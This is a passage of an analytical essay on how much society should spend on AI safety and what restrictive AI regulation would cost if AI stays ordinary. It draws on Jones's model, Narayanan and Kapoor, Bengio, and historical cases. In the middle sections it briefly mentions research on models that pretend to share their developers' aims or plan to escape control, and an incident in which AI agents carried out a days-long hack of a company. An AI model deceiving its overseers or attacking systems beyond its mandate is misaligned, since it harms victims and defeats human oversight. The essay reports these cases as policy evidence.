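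His argument depends on the *value of a statistical life*, which is what a society will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

In the model, people divide their income y between consumption and spending x on reducing the risk. After a period of T years they face extinction once, with probability δ(x), and if they survive they enjoy the rest of their lives. They choose x to maximise

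u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u is the benefit they get from consumption, V is the value of their remaining lives and β discounts the future. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The exponential term resembles the one in the earlier spending formula, but here some of the risk remains however much people spend.

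Jones uses baseline values of 1% for δ₀ and one half for φ. He also sets ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's output would eliminate, at one half, and assumes that the danger arrives after ten years. A middle-aged American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, or about 120 after discounting and subtracting the ten years that will have passed. He gives no weight to future generations.

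A simplified version of the solution makes the result easier to follow. The share of output to spend each year is approximately

φ·δ₀·120 − 1/(ξT).

The first term is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. With the baseline figures it is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 60% of a year's output. The second term subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective, which leaves 40%. This is too high because the approximation ignores that each further cut in consumption is harder to bear and that each extra dollar spent achieves less. The exact answer is 15.8% of output every year for ten years.

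The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline values.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of output a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
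| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, because the risk was very small, spending was ineffective, or both. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to about 13%.

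The weakest input is effectiveness, because nobody knows how much danger a given budget would remove. Jones therefore tries everything from no effect to almost complete success. The 65% is the share of his assumed cases in which a budget of 1% or more would be worthwhile. It can be read as the chance that such a budget is right only if one believes that his ranges describe the real uncertainty.

### The bill if there was no danger

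In Jones's baseline, spending a total of 158% of one year's output over the decade lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a one-in-300 chance of saving everyone. In the other 299 cases the money makes no difference to survival, almost always because people would have survived without it. Even if Jones's advice is right, a society that follows it should therefore expect to spend an enormous amount and see no catastrophe.

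Jones's risk figure already includes the possibility that the danger doesn't exist. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 1% if transformative AI arrives, and that there is an even chance it never will. The overall risk is then 0.5%, and best spending falls from 15.8% to 8.3%. In his equation, best spending is zero once the overall risk drops below about 0.24%. This person would reach that point if they thought the chance of no transformative AI was 76% or more. But someone who thinks the risk is 10% if the technology arrives would still spend 8.3%, even if they saw a 95% chance that it never will.

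Under minimax regret, these chances don't matter, and the regret price includes everything spent solely on preventing an AI catastrophe. Spending 1% of world output a year for ten years would cost 10% of one year's output, far below the thresholds of 150% and 285% in the illustrative matrix. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158%, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one.

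The cost also depends heavily on the model's assumption that the danger period ends after ten years. In a century without transformative AI, governments could keep renewing the safety budget, as they could a pause. Spending 1% of output every year until 2100 would cost about 74% of one year's output. Spending 8.1% would cost about 600%, roughly as much as a pause that never ended. Because the total could grow this large, a safety budget needs a rule for reducing spending.

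### What the money would still buy

Jones counts only one benefit of safety spending, a lower chance of extinction. Much of that spending would have other benefits too, so less of it would be wasted in a world of ordinary AI than his figures imply.

Spending on computer security would probably keep the most value if the danger never came. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while preparing for more dangerous models. Those repairs also protect the company and its customers from ordinary criminals. They might even be worth more in a century without transformative AI, because ordinary AI could still be very good at finding weaknesses in old software.

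Biosecurity work would also be useful if dangerous AI never came. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants, which it lists separately from AI safety, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. One fear is that AI could help somebody design a deadly virus, but better detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and faster vaccine production would also help against natural epidemics, which will keep occurring.

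Testing would keep some value, depending on what it tests. Checks on whether a medical system misses serious illnesses are useful in any future. A test for whether a model is secretly planning to escape human control may never find anything if models stay at their present level, although it could be useful sooner than expected. Redwood Research studies models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and its chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to carry out a days-long hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

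Research on superintelligence itself would lose the most value, such as proofs about how to keep a system correctable when it is far cleverer than its designers, and plans for sharing power with such systems. Some of this work might still produce good mathematics. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But a funder who wanted good mathematics would probably have chosen other problems.

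Suppose the world spends a total of 10% of one year's output on safety. Half goes to research that is worthless without transformative AI, and half goes to projects that return 80 cents of benefit per dollar even if transformative AI never comes. The loss is 5% of a year's output on the research and 1% on the projects, or 6% in total. If the projects also returned nothing, the loss would be the full 10%.

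Advocates of heavy preparation shouldn't claim too much credit for its side benefits. A security project that easily repays its cost is worth funding under light preparation too, so it doesn't narrow the gap between the two strategies. Only the benefits of the additional projects can narrow it, and these shrink as the budget grows. The first billion dollars might fix the worst weaknesses in hospital computers, while the hundredth billion might pay for a third inspection of systems that were already safe.

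### Researchers are harder to replace than dollars

Spending may also be a poor measure of the loss if the people it hires are scarce. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its work. It encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for top talent. Paying more to someone who would have done the same job anyway transfers money without wasting anything. But when higher pay attracts a researcher from another field, society loses the work they would have done there.

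A budget of $310 billion could employ 310,000 people at $1 million each, including their computing power and offices, but no such workforce exists. Most of the money would have to go on chips, training people from scratch, or hiring scientists and engineers from elsewhere. If a government tried to spend it all within a year or two, much of it would probably be wasted even if the danger were real.

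At AI companies, the same people can work on safety or on developing models. According to Mathur, Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, and has delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If AI stays an ordinary technology, the company's customers will get some improvements later than they could have, and figures for safety grants won't include that loss.

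AI laboratories face a similar choice with computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. Taking chips from customers worsens their service now, while taking them from capability research delays the better models customers would get later. Gan finds that taking chips from customers does less harm when finishing the period of rapid progress would greatly improve what they get. When the improvement would be smaller, it makes sense to take chips from capability research as well.

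Gan assumes that AI is advancing rapidly towards a dangerous level, so the model doesn't directly describe a world of ordinary AI. But its logic suggests that if progress was about to stall anyway, almost nothing would be lost by taking chips from capability research, while taking them from customers would deprive people of a service that worked. A laboratory worried about wasting its safety budget might therefore prefer to take the chips from capability research, although this would delay useful products if progress continued.

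In Gan's simulations, early use of chips for safety research that would otherwise serve customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These figures come from a calibrated model, and no laboratory has measured comparable effects. If the true probability is zero, customers give up just as much service and get no protection in return.

### How much is enough?

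Few sceptics argue for spending nothing. The newsletter essay *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* accepts the case for precaution but proposes starting with "low millions", hundreds of times less than charities now give. The money would pay academics with relevant credentials to investigate from scratch whether artificial general intelligence is likely and whether it would be dangerous. Funding would rise only if they found evidence of danger.

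The essay compares this with work on asteroids and volcanoes, where scientists start by gathering information. NASA is building a space telescope to look for threatening asteroids, and volcanologists want better monitoring. The essay argues that much AI safety funding instead assumes that the danger is real, that it will come from systems like today's, and that a particular community already understands it. Someone can favour precaution without accepting all of these assumptions.

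Another argument is that early safety work may be useless. If people in the 1890s had feared that accidental explosions of a future bomb would destroy cities, they could have done almost nothing about it, because they knew nothing of nuclear physics. By the 1940s, scientists could do a great deal. On this view, if nobody knows how general intelligence will work, a dollar spent later could achieve far more than a dollar spent today.

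This would be excellent advice if transformative AI never arrived, since it would waste almost nothing. It is also sensible if the danger is many decades away and gives plenty of warning. The risk is that the knowledge needed to make systems safe arrives at about the same time as the systems. The first nuclear bombs were built in 1945, only about three years after the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which followed decades of published physics.

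Researchers also have more to study now than the comparison with the 1890s implies. They can experiment on models that write most of an AI company's code and have broken into other companies' systems. The hack of Hugging Face is evidence that capable agents can do serious harm that their developers didn't intend, though it doesn't prove that AI threatens humanity. Under the essay's own rule, this evidence should count in favour of spending more on safety.

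In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that nobody knows how to get an AI that is more intelligent than people to behave as intended. When the possible harm includes extinction, he argues, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Bengio accepts that progress could stall and that general intelligence could take decades. But nobody can be sure that either will happen, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to establish. Most AI researchers, including Bengio himself, had not expected abilities like ChatGPT's to arrive so soon. If preparation has to begin long before a danger is certain, some of it will inevitably be for dangers that never come.

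Some critics call this Pascal's wager, an argument in which an infinite stake justifies acting on a vanishingly small chance. Bengio replies that the risk is not vanishingly small, since the median researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, and that the argument works even if the losses are terrible but finite. He agrees that such estimates can't drive policy alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would say the estimates have no sound basis at all.

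Bengio makes a good case for taking the danger seriously, but he doesn't say how much to spend. The same reasoning could support $2 billion a year or $2 trillion. He says that a rational decision must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each choice, and the main drawback he discusses is a delay to benefits such as a cure for cancer. He says little about a future in which the preparation achieves nothing. It also seems fair to ask for evidence that the spending works, since in a third of Jones's simulations the best choice is to spend nothing, in some cases because the spending would be ineffective.

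The two positions differ less on which projects to fund next than on total spending. Bengio wants more research to understand and measure the risks, which is also the first funding priority in the sceptical essay. The disagreement is about whether to build defences while that research continues. Waiting for the results is reasonable to those who think a dangerous system is at least fifty years away, but too risky to those who think one could arrive within five.

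### Two disasters that did not happen

In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a strain of swine influenza that scientists thought was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Around 45 million people, about a fifth of the population, received the vaccine between October and December, but no epidemic occurred.

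The money was a small loss, less than 0.01% of American output that year. The vaccine did more serious harm, causing roughly one additional case of Guillain–Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 cases. The syndrome is a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis and sometimes death. The government stopped the programme in December and later paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

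There is good evidence that the preparation prevented nothing in this case. The outbreak at Fort Dix had ended months before vaccinations began, and the virus didn't spread among the four-fifths of Americans who never had the vaccine. That doesn't make every part of the programme a mistake. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. That would have risked a slower response to a real epidemic, but avoided almost all the harm when none came.

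The year-2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, roughly 1% of one year's output, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion. When the date arrived, failures were few and mostly minor. In two of the more serious failures, the United States temporarily lost information from some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

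Some observers concluded that the threat had been exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had prepared little seemed to fare about as well as those that had spent heavily. If the danger had been as great as experts claimed, the unprepared should have suffered much more. He thought it would often have been better to wait and repair the systems that failed.

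Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, reply that they found real faults that would have caused serious failures. The comparison with unprepared countries is also weaker than it looks, because many of them relied less on computers. They also often used software that American and European suppliers had already corrected, so they may have benefited from other people's spending. Both sides could be partly right, since a bank could have had a few dangerous faults in its payment system and still wasted millions checking machines that never used the date.

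Some of that money also bought newer computers and a better understanding of what old systems did, which stayed useful after the deadline. The spending also had a natural end, because by the spring of 2000 everyone could see that the date had passed. A society preparing for transformative AI would have no such date.

Both cases ended quietly, so the outcome alone can't show whether the preparation was wasted. The stronger evidence was that the virus disappeared before the vaccine was ready, and that engineers had records of the faults they had repaired. AI companies can keep similar records of their security work, as Anthropic has done with its 18,000 repairs. If superintelligence never existed, research on controlling it could never produce such a record, and there would be no unprepared world to compare with.

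## What harm could restrictive regulation do in a world of ordinary AI?

The swine flu vaccine harmed some of the people it was meant to protect, and restrictions on AI could do the same. Rules that keep powerful models in a few hands could leave hospitals and software developers with weaker defences against attack. If transformative AI never arrives, the regret cost of such rules includes this extra danger as well as lost output. The estimated direct cost of complying with AI rules is small, but rules that slow growth slightly for many decades could cause much larger losses, especially if nobody repeals them.

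### The case against limiting who has powerful AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models would do harm if AI stayed a normal technology. They call these policies *nonproliferation* because all of them limit who can obtain powerful AI. They accept that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI became superintelligent, because it would leave governments with only a handful of developers to watch.

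In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce restrictions on who may build advanced AI. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Governments would need harsher measures every year to keep the same degree of control.

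Where restrictive rules worked, fewer companies would supply AI. Many products would rely on the same model, and one weakness could expose all of them, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of the few remaining developers would have the deep access to models that safety research needs. If somebody leaked a model, society might have few other defences, because it had relied on restricting access to it.

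Training models to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem either, because it is rarely possible to tell from a request how someone will use the answer. A criminal who wants to steal passwords may ask only for a persuasive email, as a marketing department might. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack no matter who or what wrote the email.

Defenders also need powerful AI. Google has added language models to its *fuzzing* tools, which feed unusual inputs into programs to find bugs, and the models have helped it discover security flaws in open-source software. A company can search its own systems this way before attackers do. If AI developers make their models useless for finding bugs, the company loses that advantage, while a determined attacker can train another model.

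The enforcement problem makes the others worse. A rule that only the law-abiding follow would take tools away from hospitals but not from criminals. It would also provide less protection in the dangerous scenario. In the illustrative matrix used earlier, if heavy preparation fails more than 30% of the time, and each failure leaves the world as exposed as light preparation would, moderate preparation becomes the minimax-regret choice. This is true even though the loss from heavy preparation when there is no danger is still only 15%. Unreliable enforcement may therefore be a better argument against nonproliferation than the losses nonproliferation would cause in a world of ordinary AI.

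### How much danger could restrictions add?

Extra cyberattacks alone probably wouldn't change the recommended strategy. Suppose, using invented figures, that attacks cost the world 1% of output a year and restrictions increased that loss by a tenth. The extra loss by 2100 would total only about 7% of one year's output. The added attacks would have to cost almost 4% of world output every year to reach the matrix's switching value of 285%.

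Concentrated power is harder to include in such a calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the weakening of democracy are more important risks than a machine takeover. Defending against superintelligence calls for central control, which could make these other risks worse. They therefore doubt that governments can find a compromise that suits both futures.

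A computer scientist with posts at OpenAI and Harvard describes a similar conflict between controlling AI and distributing it in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. The author worries that a pause could entrench today's leading laboratories, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested bombs, but was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan includes published research and wide access to AI. How much a restriction concentrates power evidently depends on its design. A licence that only three companies could afford would do more damage than a capability limit that applied to everybody.

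### Can anyone put a price on lost liberty?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a *speculative* risk. They mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. They consider nuclear war different because more observation is unlikely to show whether it will happen.

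The AI Futures Project doubts that this distinction is sound. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The project also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. It thinks people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they knew they were safe.

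Waiting for firm evidence can also delay action on the everyday harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites their rejection of probability estimates for AI risk alongside policy adviser Jacob Helberg's argument that there wasn't enough evidence of discrimination by AI to justify rules against it.

Minimax regret avoids the dispute about probabilities, but it still requires an estimate of every loss, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reliable way to measure the benefits people forgo when governments restrict AI. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop models restricts freedom in a way that paying for defences does not, even if the two policies cost the same. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many scholars opposed California's 2024 AI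 safety bill because they found its justification unconvincing.

Leaving liberty out of the table gives no weight to its loss. A planner could instead rule out every strategy that violates the liberal principle before comparing the rest, but that might exclude heavy preparation without comparing it with the alternatives. Supporters of licensing could also appeal to the same principle, since reasonable people can object to companies exposing them to a risk of death.

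### Thompson's objection and the reply

Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, and that new technologies often go through a period of safety chaos before regulators catch up. But he doesn't think AI's risks are normal. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe his argument, AI models develop abilities that surprise even their developers, and these could quickly become dangerous in fields such as hacking and biology. He concludes that the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

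This seriously challenges the idea of a regret price. If ordinary AI can help someone start a deadly epidemic, a restriction might save lives even in a century without transformative AI. Light preparation would then no longer be the best strategy for that century, and the regret price of heavy preparation would fall, perhaps to zero. Slow adoption by businesses doesn't protect against such an attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using AI.

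They answered Thompson in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they set out what makes a government intervention extraordinary. Such an intervention restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, burdens companies for harms that other people would cause, and relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. A measure needn't do all three to count, but the more of them it does, the stronger its justification should be.

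Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts have partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rival states can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would soon have to ban open-weight models, approve each new release and perhaps restrict researchers' travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop.

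Their alternative is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Fuzzing tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of bugs for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, and software became safer without a licensing regime. Governments could build similar resilience in biology by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

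This history is encouraging, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds were able to bring down major websites during the change, and that government help might have reduced the damage. They also admit that the United States government has a poor record of funding resilience. It is unfair to compare an imperfect licensing regime with a resilience programme that has not been put into practice. But a government too disorganised to protect its hospitals might also run a licensing regime badly.

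The two sides disagree less about short delays. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a model like it without warning would probably have been legal in the United States but could have done serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months would do little harm if AI stayed ordinary, and might prevent some attacks.

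The answer then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that defenders will gain more in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, but is less certain about biology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy because they are wrong about AI. If AI is exceptionally powerful, she argues, slowing down the defenders would be especially dangerous.

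### What do AI rules cost companies?

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would add between €6,000 and €7,000 to the price of an average system costing about €170,000. Checking that the system complied would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these would add 5% to 9% to the price.

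Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce European investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that he had misread their figures, because the highest costs applied only to high-risk systems at companies that met none of the requirements already. Both estimates are forecasts from before the Act became law.

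Even Mueller's €31 billion is only about 0.04% of the EU's output a year. His prediction about investment is more worrying. If ordinary AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, and similar rules worldwide reduced that by a fifth, growth would be 0.1 percentage points lower. By 2100 the total loss would be about 275% of one year's output, close to the matrix's switching value of 285%. The regret cost therefore depends much more on whether the rules cause a small permanent slowdown than on the cost of paperwork. Nobody has measured that slowdown for AI.

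American estimates also vary with how many firms a rule covers. In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It later narrowed the rules and lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion, or around 0.03% of the state's output. Many of these costs are unrelated to AI.

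Laws aimed only at the largest AI developers cost much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require those companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock point out that developers were already producing similar documents voluntarily. They are even less concerned about a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, expected more work than that, a total of 5,000 hours a year, but even at $200 an hour this would cost only $1 million.

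Some rules could save money in a world of ordinary AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid, and that clear rules issued in 2016 encouraged people to use small drones. But rules can impose needless costs by treating a whole field as dangerous. For example, an insurer might use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms, but only the first use can do a customer much harm.

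### Germany's nuclear power stations

Winter and Bullock say that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people burned fossil fuels instead and breathed the pollution. That figure depends on how many reactors the world would have built under lighter rules, which nobody can observe. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied a narrower question in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022).

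Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Jarvis and his co-authors used machine learning and hourly power plant data to estimate how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, estimated a cost of about $12 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

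The study also considered what Germany had gained, and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. This is evidence that a precaution can kill more people than it saves, even in a rich country with competent regulators.

The loss was about 0.1% to 0.3% of German output a year. If restrictions on AI cost the world the same share every year until 2100, the total would be 7% to 20% of one year's world output. That is similar to the loss from a five-year pause followed by a full recovery, and well below the thresholds in the matrix.

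The comparison has several limits. The economists knew how much electricity the reactors could produce because the reactors already existed, but the most important products of future AI models may not exist yet. Germany's substitute was also unusually deadly because of coal smoke. A firm that can't get a new AI model will use an older one or hire more people, which may be expensive but rarely harms anyone's health. Germany could also import electricity, whereas a worldwide restriction on AI would leave no country to import from. The study is evidence that a precaution's side effects can outweigh its benefits, but it is weaker evidence that restricting AI would cost 0.1% or 0.3% of output.

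### Do governments undo their mistakes?

A common defence of heavy preparation is that people can repair mistakes in a world of ordinary AI, for instance by lifting a restriction that turns out to be pointless, but can't recover from extinction. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) adds that waiting is also a decision, and compares it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up.

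The regret cost depends heavily on how quickly governments repair a mistake and whether the economy then recovers. A rule that lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points until 2100 would cost about 275% of a year's output. Repealing it after ten years would reduce the loss to 10% if the economy caught up over the next ten, or to about 69% if it never did.

The history of encryption supports the optimists. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed *backdoors* that would let it read private messages. It also began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, court rulings and government decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

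The repair took most of a decade, though, and was incomplete. To comply with the export rules, companies had built weak encryption into their products. In 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version and that attackers could exploit it to read supposedly secure traffic.

Germany never reversed its nuclear phase-out. During the energy crisis of 2022, it kept its last three reactors open for only a few extra months and closed them in April 2023. Belgium repealed its phase-out law, but that took 22 years, and three reactors had closed by then. Some government powers last even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand government surveillance, which Americans have come to accept.

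These few cases suggest what helps governments correct their mistakes, though they can't establish how often governments do so. The encryption rules hurt a growing industry that knew what it was losing and could go to court. In Germany, the people killed by coal smoke couldn't know that the nuclear closures had caused their illness. Restrictions on AI could resemble either case. Developers shut out by a licensing law would fight it, but companies with licences might defend it because it kept out competitors, and patients wouldn't know which treatments it had prevented.

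A rule is also harder to remove when it is written into statute. The Biden administration's reporting rule rested on an executive order, and it was abandoned before it took effect, after President Trump revoked that order. Repealing a statute takes another act of Congress, and Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. They add that regulation tends to be hard to change once a country has committed to it.

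Technology can make a law harmless before anyone repeals it. Congress regulated digital home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law irrelevant. But an outdated AI law could instead become stricter in effect. A law that required a licence for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would eventually cover small businesses and university laboratories if that much computing power became cheap.

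### Which measures cost least?

The table ranks measures by the regret each would likely cause if it stayed in force until 2100. The estimates are rough and compare each measure with having no such rule.

| Measure | Main loss if AI stays ordinary | Rough price, % of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties for the largest developers | Staff time, some risk of leaked secrets | Below 0.01 |
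| Whistleblower protection | Occasional unfounded lawsuits | Close to zero |
| State expertise and testing | Salaries and equipment | 0.6 if it costs $10 billion a year |
| Rules for high-risk uses, as in the EU | Paperwork, delayed products | 3 at Mueller's figure, more if investment falls |
| Licences for frontier models | Slower growth, less competition | 28 for every 0.01 points off annual growth |
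| Ban on open-weight models | The same, plus weaker defenders and less outside research | At least as much for the same effect on growth |

The first three measures cost so little that even a large error in the estimates wouldn't matter. The last two could also cost little if they barely affected growth, but a licensing regime that took 0.1 percentage points off growth would cost many times as much as all the others in the table combined.

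A ban on open-weight models has an advantage the table leaves out, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This matters a great deal in the dangerous scenario, but in a world of ordinary AI the same ban could keep useful models from researchers and small companies for decades.

### Two packages of cheap measures

A government can combine cheap measures into a single strategy that it chooses once. One example is Narayanan and Kapoor's set of "no regret" policies, which includes the measures in light and moderate preparation, along with protection for institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.

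Of these measures, strengthening labour markets could cost far more than a reporting rule, although it might be worth doing even without AI. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, favoured similar "robust" measures in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin. He thought many steps against catastrophic risks would also make AI products more reliable and help prevent present harms, such as teenage suicides in which chatbots play a part.

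Winter and Bullock use the term *radical optionality* for a set of policies that would prepare governments to regulate AI without regulating it much yet. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. They would also write flexible rules, some taking effect only if a specified danger appeared. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), a summary from the institute Winter directs, describes the aim as improving safety without significantly burdening innovation.

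The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money on it. They assume transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a given measure was wasted. They say most of the package would become redundant if progress stalled. Its regret cost would then be the money already spent, plus whatever governments kept spending out of habit.

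Critics might worry that officials with new powers would look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously and deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract. They want elected politicians to oversee the agencies, and they consider reporting duties and testing much harder to abuse.

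Radical optionality may offer too little protection if the danger is real. Suppose it costs 2% of a year's output, like moderate preparation in the matrix. If the danger appears, the government either acts in time and gets the same protection as heavy preparation, or acts too late and gets none. If heavy preparation has a regret price of 15%, minimax regret favours radical optionality only if the government would act in time in at least 98.5% of cases. If the regret price is 285%, about 68% is enough.

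Winter and Bullock themselves say that Congress legislates slowly and agencies struggle to hire AI experts, so 98.5% looks far out of reach. Even 68% might be optimistic, although a government that had spent years preparing should act faster than today's.

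## How much does the answer depend on how the losses are valued?

In a world without transformative AI, a five-year pause followed by a full recovery causes so small a loss that most ways of valuing it lead to the same recommendation, but the recommendation often depends on the valuation if the pause never ends.

Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change the answer, because all the regrets change in proportion. A valuation matters only if it changes the size of losses in one future relative to losses in another. Anyone who revalues the losses from a pause therefore has to revalue the catastrophe by the same standard, which sometimes reverses the result.

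In the illustrative matrix used earlier, heavy preparation is the minimax-regret choice until the regret price reaches 285% of one year's world output. This switching value is the difference between moderate and heavy preparation when the danger is real. Moderate preparation lets through 398 of harm and heavy preparation 100, a difference of 298, but moderate preparation also costs 13 less. If a valuation multiplies the harm by m, the switching value becomes

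298m − 13.

This figure can be compared with the earlier estimates of a pause's regret cost, which assumed that newer models would add 0.25 percentage points a year to growth. A five-year pause costs 6% of one year's world output if the economy catches up within five years, and 90% if the gap lasts until 2100. An endless pause costs 690%.

### Market output and discounting

Valued at market output, both five-year pauses cost less than 285 and the endless pause costs more. Market output leaves out some of what people would lose, such as free services, time saved at home and possibly liberty. If the unmeasured benefits of newer models were as large as the measured ones, the three costs would double to 12, 180 and 1,380, and still only the endless pause would cost more than 285. Total benefits would have to be more than three times the measured ones before the cost of a lasting gap reached 285.

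The figures also hold world output constant. If output grows by 2% a year and a dollar in 2090 counts as much as a dollar today, the lasting gap costs about 210% of today's annual output and the endless pause about 1,900%. A catastrophe in twenty years would also destroy about one and a half times as much. This raises the switching value to 430, so again only the endless pause is too expensive.

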